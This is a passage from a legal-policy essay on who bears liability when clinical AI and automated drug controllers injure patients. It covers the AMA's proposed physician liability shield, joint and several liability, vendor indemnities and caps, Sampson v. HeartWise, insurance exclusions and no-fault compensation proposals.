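The third step is well supported when a fault triggers no alarm, but weak when the device clearly signals the fault. The fourth step is harder to test. The mock-jury experiments don't settle it because participants judged only the physician, so someone who thought the radiologist 20 per cent to blame and the software company 80 per cent couldn't say so. In *Singh v. Edwards Lifesciences*, where jurors could choose between the developer and the hospital, they put nearly all of the fault on the developer. *Doctors want liability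 shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites the view of Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, that courts are increasingly holding the companies behind AI systems responsible. However, courts have decided few such cases, and a settlement can place the blame on a clinician without any court considering the developer.

The main argument for holding clinicians liable is that it gives them a reason to stay vigilant. A nurse can check the device's gauge in a few seconds, which nobody at the developer's office can do. If she could never be liable for an automated dose, she would have one less reason to check. The double-reading study gives this argument some support, because a radiologist who knew about the study would have a legal reason to look twice.

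That reply is convincing for precautions a clinician can take, such as re-levelling a gauge or answering an alarm. It doesn't justify liability for failing to see a fault that the device concealed, because the threat of a lawsuit can't make the fault visible. The threat may also encourage the wrong precautions. Bernstein worries about defensive medicine, in which physicians order unnecessary scans to protect themselves. With a closed-loop device, a nurse may protect herself by leaving the controller running, especially if her employer could also discipline her for overriding it.

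Negligence law already sets roughly the right standard, since it holds clinicians only to what a careful person could have done. But it is hard to get a jury to apply that standard to a clinician who had a stop button within reach. To do so, jurors need to hear what the screen showed, how many patients the clinician had, and how long the drug takes to act.

### The American Medical Association's liability shield

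In November 2026, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when AI products injure patients. As Bettelheim describes the proposal, physicians would be protected only if they had used the product as intended. AI companies would have to carry adequate liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance data. If a hospital, insurer or vendor required physicians to use a particular product that then made a harmful error, that organisation would be responsible.

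*AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the AMA had already published a liability framework in October that divided responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems. Nashville Medical News reported an earlier AMA policy under which whoever mandates the use of AI must accept all resulting liability, and developers of autonomous clinical systems must accept liability for system failures and misdiagnoses.

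In the AMA's best example, an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician cannot check the data it used. The misplaced gauge is a similar problem, except that someone at the bedside could have checked it.

The physician's liability shield depends heavily on what "as intended" means, and the developer writes the instructions that define it. If the manual for the norepinephrine pump required "continuous supervision by a qualified clinician", almost any injury could suggest that supervision had lapsed, and the physician would lose the shield. A legislature could avoid this by protecting physicians who take the precautions that are practical on an ordinary ward.

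The proposal also protects only physicians. In the norepinephrine case, the nurse supervised the pump, and protecting the physician would leave her as the only clinician to sue. She had even less say in choosing the device than the physician did, so a law based on lack of control should arguably protect her too.

The AMA's position on liability is in some tension with its other positions. The AMA says its delegates adopted a policy in June 2026 that AI should be an assistive tool under physicians' oversight and "not an autonomous decision-maker". A developer could fairly ask why physicians should keep authority over AI but not answer for its mistakes. The AMA could reply that oversight makes physicians responsible for how they use a product, not for defects they couldn't detect. This distinction is reasonable for software that gives advice, but it is harder to apply to a device that acts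 first, because the physician can only notice a mistake afterward.

The more serious objection is that a shield could leave an injured patient without a claim against anyone. If the controller had premarket approval, *Riegel* may bar the claim against the developer. If the hospital maintained the pump, trained its staff and had no warning of the fault, the patient may have no claim against the hospital either. A physician who carelessly ignored the cuff reading might then be the only party who could be liable, and a broadly worded shield would remove that claim too.

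Compulsory insurance wouldn't help patients whose claims against a company are preempted, because liability insurance pays only when the insured company is liable, however large the policy. It would still be useful when a small developer loses in court and then goes bankrupt.

The objection has less force when the physician did nothing wrong, because the patient would lose that malpractice claim anyway. In those cases the shield mainly spares the physician the cost and strain of a lawsuit. Its effect on compensation depends on how many negligent physicians it would also protect, which in turn depends on how strictly courts read the requirement to use the product as intended. A safer version would apply only when the patient can bring the same claim against the developer or the hospital. For the devices that control treatment most directly, that condition would not be easy to meet unless Congress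 changed the preemption rule, and device companies would oppose that change.

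## How the loss is divided, and how contracts shift it

If a jury found the developer, the hospital and the nurse all at fault for the stroke, it would normally assign each a percentage of the blame. State law then determines how much the patient can collect from each, and the vendor's contract may determine which company bears the loss in the end.

### Joint liability, several liability and contribution

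Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole award from any defendant the jury held liable, whatever that defendant's share of the fault. Under several-only liability, each defendant owes only its own share. The difference matters most when a defendant can't pay. If a small developer has gone bankrupt, a hospital that was also held liable must cover the developer's share under joint and several liability, while the patient loses that share under several-only liability.

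A defendant that has paid more than its share can usually sue the others for the excess, which lawyers call contribution. The right normally exists only against someone who was also liable to the patient. In many states, a developer that settles with the patient in good faith owes the hospital no contribution. A hospital that settles first can usually seek contribution only if its settlement also released the developer, so it has to negotiate that release while the developer is not yet paying anything.

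Most states mix the two rules. Pennsylvania generally makes a defendant jointly liable only if it bears at least 60 per cent of the fault, and Texas only if it bears more than half. California keeps joint liability for economic losses, such as medical bills and lost earnings, but makes each defendant pay only its own share of damages for pain and suffering. Alabama keeps joint and several liability and generally allows no contribution, so the defendant the patient collects from may bear the whole loss.

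Whichever rule applies, the hospital owes an employed nurse's percentage as well as its own, because it is vicariously liable for her.

### The clauses that move the loss

An **indemnity clause** in the vendor's favour often includes a duty to defend, so the hospital must pay the vendor's lawyers even if the patient loses. A narrow clause makes the hospital cover only the part of a loss that it caused. A broader one makes it cover every claim arising from use of the system unless the vendor alone was at fault, and some drafts remove that exception.

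Contracts often pair "indemnify" with "hold harmless". Many courts treat the two as a single promise, but others read "hold harmless" as a release of the hospital's own claims against the vendor, which could include its claim for contribution.

A **liability cap** limits what the hospital can recover from the vendor, often to the previous year's fees. It can be unclear whether a cap covers contribution claims, because they come from tort law, not the contract. A cap on claims "under this agreement" might not cover them, but one on claims "arising out of or relating to" the agreement probably would. If the vendor only resells the device, the cap may not protect the developer unless the contract says so.

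**Disclaimers** remove promises that the law would otherwise add to a sale, such as the promise that a product is fit for its ordinary purpose. A seller can generally disclaim these promises when selling to another business if the wording is conspicuous. The disclaimer weakens the hospital's claim for breach of contract, but it doesn't stop an injured patient from suing over a defect.

Some contracts also state that clinicians make all medical decisions. This clause does not itself change who pays for harm, but vendors use it as evidence that they never took on the task that went wrong.

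### An $8 million illustration

In a hypothetical case, a patient wins $8 million. The jury assigns 50 per cent of the fault ($4 million) to the developer, which is also the vendor, 35 per cent ($2.8 million) to the hospital and 15 per cent ($1.2 million) to a clinician the hospital employs. The state applies joint and several liability and allows contribution, and the patient collects the full $8 million from the hospital.

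If no contract clause changes the split, the hospital recovers the developer's $4 million share and bears the other $4 million, which is its own share plus the clinician's. If a $400,000 cap applies to that recovery, the hospital recovers only $400,000 and bears $7.6 million. If the hospital also promised to indemnify the vendor for the vendor's own fault, it would have to return anything it recovered, so it would bear the full $8 million.

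The result changes if the state uses several-only liability.

| Contract term | Hospital's final cost under joint and several liability | Hospital's final cost under several-only liability |
|---|---|---|
| No cap or indemnity | $4 million | $4 million |
| $400,000 cap on recovery from the vendor | $7.6 million | $4 million |
| Indemnity covering the vendor's own fault | $8 million | $8 million |

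Under several-only liability, the patient collects $4 million directly from the developer. The cap doesn't bind the patient, who never agreed to it, and the hospital has no excess payment to recover from the developer. The indemnity still costs the hospital just as much, because the developer pays the patient and then recovers the money from the hospital. A hospital in a several-only state can worry less about the cap, at least for patient injuries, but has just as much reason to resist the indemnity.

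Mixed rules give results in between. Suppose $6 million of the award is for medical care and lost earnings and $2 million is for pain and suffering. Under a rule like California's, the patient could collect $7 million from the hospital. This ignores California's separate limit on pain and suffering awards against health care providers. With the cap, the hospital would get back $400,000 of the $3 million it paid beyond its own share, and would bear $6.6 million.

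A hospital can use the same numbers to estimate how much to pay to remove the cap. If there is a 0.5 per cent chance of such an injury during the contract, removing the cap under joint and several liability is worth 0.005 × $3.6 million, or $18,000. A hospital that cannot easily absorb a sudden $3.6 million loss should be willing to pay somewhat more.

### Who pays when federal law blocks the claim

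If the device had premarket approval and federal law preempts the patient's claim against the developer, somebody else has to bear the developer's $4 million, even though the fault may be the same.

| Rule | Patient receives | Hospital pays | Developer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint and several liability | $8 million | $8 million | Nothing |
| Several-only, and jurors may assign fault to the developer | $4 million | $4 million | Nothing |
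| Several-only, and jurors may not | $8 million | $8 million | Nothing |

Under joint and several liability, the hospital pays the developer's share. It normally can't recover that share through contribution, because the developer was never liable to the patient.

Under several-only liability, how much the patient recovers depends on whether jurors may assign fault to a company the patient cannot sue. If they may, half the fault goes to the developer and the patient never receives that half of the award. Otherwise, jurors must divide all the fault between the hospital and the clinician, which in the original proportions is 70 and 30 per cent, and the hospital is liable for both shares.

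Where jurors are allowed to assign fault to a developer that is not a party to the lawsuit, the hospital has every reason to encourage them to do so. The hospital would have to prove the defect with its own experts, while the patient's lawyers would defend a design they would have attacked if the law had let them.

A contract might shift the developer's share of the loss back to the developer. Preemption displaces requirements that a state imposes, and a company that promises to indemnify a hospital has arguably imposed the requirement on itself. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly about cigarette companies' express warranties in *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), though courts have disagreed about applying that reasoning to approved medical devices. No court appears to have ruled on such an indemnity for a closed-loop device. A hospital would still be sensible to ask for one that applies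 whether or not the patient could have sued the vendor, because for an approved device it may be the hospital's only way to recover money from the developer.

### What vendors have asked for

The argument over these clauses began with health records software. In a 2009 *JAMA* paper, *Health Care Information Technology Vendors' "Hold Harmless" Clause*, the sociologist Ross Koppel and the software designer David Kreda argued that contracts freed vendors from almost all liability, even when a software fault contributed to a patient's injury and the staff had followed the vendor's instructions. Vendors replied that they did not practise medicine and that clinicians, as learned intermediaries, should catch the software's mistakes. Koppel and Kreda answered that clinicians could not foresee some of them. In 2010, a task force of the American Medical Informatics Association called hold-harmless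 clauses unethical when they absolve vendors of responsibility for defects in their software.

It is hard to say how much has changed, because nobody appears to have counted these clauses in contracts for AI that controls treatment. The available evidence comes from people who negotiate the terms or complain about them. *Clinical AI liability lands on you not the vendor* (KevinMD, 2026), an opinion article, criticises companies whose terms put the risk of the model's mistakes on the clinician's licence. It calls this approach "Assume nothing, disclaim everything" and considers it tolerable for scheduling software but not for software that writes a suicide risk assessment. It also urges investors to ask founders how they divide liability with the prescribing clinician.

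ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care*, a law firm's guide, suggests that hospitals can at least bargain over indemnities. It says AI vendors may resist broad indemnities, especially when they use a customer's data to improve models for other clients, and recommends that indemnity clauses expressly cover claims about algorithmic bias. Bias coverage is useful for software that ranks patients, but a hospital buying a drug controller should first make sure the clause covers physical injury.

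The fairest simple term would make each company pay the share of a judgment that reflects its own fault, with no cap for injuries to patients. A vendor may reasonably object that one verdict could bankrupt it, in which case the parties could set a separate, higher cap for patient injuries, equal to the insurance the vendor must carry. In the illustration, setting that cap at $3 million would reduce the hospital's final cost from $7.6 million to $5 million.

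### What *Sampson v. HeartWise* decided

The best-known American case on a contract term leaving medical decisions to clinicians involved the Alabama heart-screening tool. The developer did not escape the lawsuit. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, credit the term with protecting the developer from liability, but the court's opinion is narrower than that.

Joshua Sampson was 29 when he went to Isaac Health, a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, in August 2015. His father had died of a congenital heart defect, and Sampson wanted to know whether he had inherited it. Two family physicians owned the clinic, which licensed a screening programme from HeartWise. Clinic staff performed up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to Texas, where HeartWise's staff entered them into software that marked each result normal or abnormal.

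Sampson's report marked the ultrasound measurements of his heart's main pumping chamber as normal. HeartWise probably never received the images, and one of the physicians testified that nobody had interpreted them before Sampson died. According to his mother, a nurse practitioner told him he had a clean bill of health. Seventeen days later he collapsed at home and died of an abnormal heart rhythm caused by a congenital heart condition.

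FindLaw's copy of *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* includes the relevant parts of the licence. Under the licence, HeartWise agreed to help manage the clinic's business and process patients' reports. It also provided that the clinic "retains final decision-making authority with respect to patient care" and that nothing in the agreement restricted the clinic's traditional practice of medicine.

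In May 2023, the Alabama Supreme Court upheld the negligence ruling in HeartWise's favour. Based on the licence, it found that HeartWise had undertaken to supply the software, enter the data correctly and return the report. The physicians were responsible for interpreting scans and referring patients to specialists. However, the court accepted that a serious mistake in a report could foreseeably injure a patient, and it treated data entry and the accuracy of the software's protocols as HeartWise's responsibility.

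Sampson's widow, Alicia, lost because she had not alleged a mistake in either of them and had no evidence of one. On appeal she argued that HeartWise had designed the programme badly, but her complaint did not include that claim and her own experts did not support it. Her cardiologist testified that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should not have put a 29-year-old through it, which he called "not a fault of HeartWise". The court added that her allegations concerned medical care, which Alabama's malpractice statute governs, but both sides agreed that the statute did not apply to HeartWise. Justia's summary of *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al* attributes the negligence ruling to "multiple reasons".

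Two parts of the case survived. Alicia Sampson alleged that HeartWise's website misrepresented what the screening could detect. The court allowed her fraud allegations against HeartWise to continue because there was enough evidence that her husband had relied on the website. It did not decide whether the website was false or whether it caused his death, because HeartWise had not raised those points in the trial court. One justice dissented, partly because her husband had answered "Sister" on a form asking how he had heard about the clinic. The fraud allegations against the clinic failed because he saw its sign and brochure only after arriving for his appointment.

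The negligence allegations against the clinic and its physicians also went back to the trial court, because the trial judge had dismissed them even though those defendants had never asked for that. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the physicians had been careless.

*Sampson* therefore supports the narrow rule that a licence can help show which tasks a software company took on, and that a patient who complains only about someone else's task will lose. The case doesn't establish that a company can avoid liability for its own defective software by writing in its licence that doctors make the final decision.

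HeartWise compared its product to an X-ray, which a physician orders and then interprets. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* uses a similar tool as a teaching case. It is a hypothetical sepsis detector that scans 60 factors in a patient's record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when the predicted risk reaches 25 per cent. The nurse then decides what to do. A clause leaving decisions to clinicians describes both products fairly accurately, but it doesn't describe a closed-loop controller that changes a norepinephrine dose every few seconds, because the developer built it to choose the dose. A careful lawyer would also plead a design defect from the start and find an expert to support it.

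The fraud ruling creates a risk for vendors whose advertising promises more than their contracts do. If a vendor's website advertised a pump that "manages blood pressure so your nurses don't have to", the hospital could claim that it relied on a false statement, even though the contract said that nurses remained responsible. The hospital is more likely to make this claim than a sedated patient in intensive care, because its purchasing committee may have read the website and the patient will not have.

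### When courts refuse to enforce these clauses

American courts usually enforce caps and indemnities between companies, on the theory that each could have bargained for different terms. The rule in *Tunkl*, which protected a patient from a hospital's release, helps a hospital much less against a vendor, but the hospital still has several arguments against enforcement.

The first is that the clause does not clearly cover the vendor's own negligence. Courts read such indemnities strictly. In *Ethyl Corp. v. Daniel Construction* (1987), the Texas Supreme Court required the contract to state specifically that it covers the negligence of the party it protects. Texas also requires the clause to be conspicuous. A promise to indemnify the vendor for "all claims arising from use of the system" would probably not be specific enough. In the illustration, the hospital would then not owe the indemnity,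 and would bear $7.6 million if the cap still applied or $4 million if it did not.

Courts are also reluctant to protect a company from liability for extreme carelessness. In *Sommer v. Federal Signal* (1992), a dispatcher at a fire alarm company misunderstood a phone call and ignored signals from a Manhattan skyscraper, and a fire spread. New York's highest court held that neither a release nor a limit on damages would protect the company if it had been grossly negligent. California law voids contracts that exempt a person from responsibility for fraud or wilful injury. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the state's Supreme Court held that this rule also voids clauses that only limit damages for wilful injury.

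A developer that knew its controllers were overdosing patients and kept quiet would have trouble relying on a liability cap under either rule. Edwards, which knew about its heart monitor's software defect for six years, would have faced this problem if the hospital had been the one seeking compensation. But if an ordinary programming mistake caused the harm, a court would probably enforce the cap against a hospital that had agreed to it.

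Legislatures can go further and restrict indemnities by statute. Most states do this for construction contracts, because large contractors used to push the cost of their own negligence onto smaller ones. In 1997, Texas voided clauses that made physicians indemnify health insurers for the insurers' own conduct. Neither kind of law would normally cover a contract for an infusion pump, but a legislature could use the Texas statute as a model for one that did. Some public hospitals already have a simpler defence, because state law bars them from agreeing to indemnify a private company.

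The European Union's new Product Liability Directive bars developers from limiting by contract what they owe an injured person. It mostly leaves hospitals and companies free to divide the loss between themselves under national law. Germany restricts these arrangements more than most American states do, since its courts can strike down unfair standard terms even between businesses.

### What insurance pays for

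Each party in the illustration would normally have some insurance. The hospital's professional liability policy covers negligence by the hospital and its employees, although many large hospital systems pay the first few million dollars of each claim themselves. A physician in private practice often has a policy that pays up to $1 million a claim, which would not fully cover a $1.2 million share. The developer needs product liability insurance. A software company that carries only technology or cyber policies may not be covered for bodily injury.

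A hospital's insurance may not cover its promise to indemnify a vendor. Professional liability insurers often exclude liability that the insured has only because it agreed to it in a contract. The hospital's insurer might therefore pay the $4 million that reflects the hospital's and its clinician's own fault but refuse the other $4 million, which the hospital owes because it promised to cover the vendor. General liability policies sometimes cover such promises, but they commonly exclude injuries from medical care. Before signing an indemnity, a hospital should ask its insurer whether its policies cover it.

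Contracts can also limit how much the hospital's insurer recovers. An insurer that pays the patient normally takes over the hospital's right to pursue the developer (subrogation), but gets no greater rights than the hospital had. If a contract caps the hospital's recovery from the developer at $400,000, the insurer can recover no more than that. The insurer may raise the hospital's premium to make up the difference, and could refuse to pay at all if the hospital gave away its rights in breach of the policy.

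Exclusions for AI are a newer problem. Since January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has offered optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These would not apply to a pump that runs on a PID formula. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for professional and management policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. If a hospital's policy contained similar wording, the insurer might refuse to cover an overdose caused by a learned controller, and the two sides could argue for months over whether a simpler controller counts as AI. It is unclear how many hospital malpractice policies contain such exclusions.

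### Proposals for a different division

**The AMA's issue brief.** The AMA published its framework for dividing liability on 29 October 2026, and *Who's responsible when clinical AI goes wrong?* (Muoio, 2026) reported it the next day. According to Bruce, the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses. The AMA's reasoning predates the brief. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former AMA president, argued in an interview with TechNation that the developer, the implementer or the organisation that bought the technology will often be the party able to reduce the risk, and that it is "misguided" to put all the liability on the end user.

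Indemnities can leave a developer with little financial reason to fix its own defects, so it is reasonable to criticise them. In the illustration, the developer bears half the fault but pays nothing under the indemnity. But if vendors kept their caps, banning indemnities alone would reduce the hospital's final cost only from $8 million to $7.6 million. A law would also have to restrict caps on contribution, and vendors would then raise their prices. That is not a reason to reject the idea, since the price of a device should include the cost of the injuries its defects cause, but it does mean hospitals would save less than the full $4 million.

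**Common enterprise liability** would treat the companies behind an AI system as a single enterprise. David Vladeck, a law professor and former head of consumer protection at the US Federal Trade Commission, proposed it for driverless cars in *Machines without Principals* (2014), and legal scholars have since discussed it for medicine. An injured person could recover damages from any company in the group without showing which one made the mistake. The patient with the stroke would not have to prove whether the fault lay in the pump, the controller or the connection between them. The companies would also have more reason to share their logs, because each could have to pay for a problem that only another could see.

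Under common enterprise liability, a careful hospital might pay for a careless developer's mistake. The companies could correct that by dividing the loss in their contracts, but the one with more bargaining power would set the terms, and a dominant vendor could insist on the same caps and indemnities as before. Common enterprise liability would therefore be fair between the companies only if the law limited those clauses, however well it worked for patients. A state that adopted it would also face federal preemption for approved devices.

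**No-fault compensation** would pay injured patients from a fund without requiring proof that anyone was careless. New Zealand compensates people for treatment injuries this way and generally bars them from suing for compensatory damages. The United States has a similar programme for some vaccine injuries, funded by a tax of 75 cents for each disease a dose prevents. A fund for closed-loop devices could charge hospitals a levy each time they used one. As a hypothetical example, if hospitals treated 200,000 patients a year with automatic drug control and 20 of them suffered injuries averaging $1 million, a levy of $100 a patient would cover the compensation but not the administrative costs.

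A fund would help the patient whose claim against the developer is preempted and whose hospital did nothing wrong. It would also spare the nurse a trial over whether she should have noticed the gauge.

The fund's main weakness is that a flat levy costs a careless company no more than a careful one. The fund could charge more to developers and hospitals with worse records, but it would then have to investigate who caused each injury, which would bring back much of the dispute it was meant to avoid. Even with a flat levy, it would have to decide whether the device caused the harm, which is easier for a burn from an overheated catheter than for a stroke in someone who was already critically ill. A list of injuries that the fund presumes a device caused, such as a stroke during a logged overdose, would settle many of those claims, but only if the log recorded the patient's true blood pressure,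 unlike the incorrect reading of 65 in the norepinephrine case.
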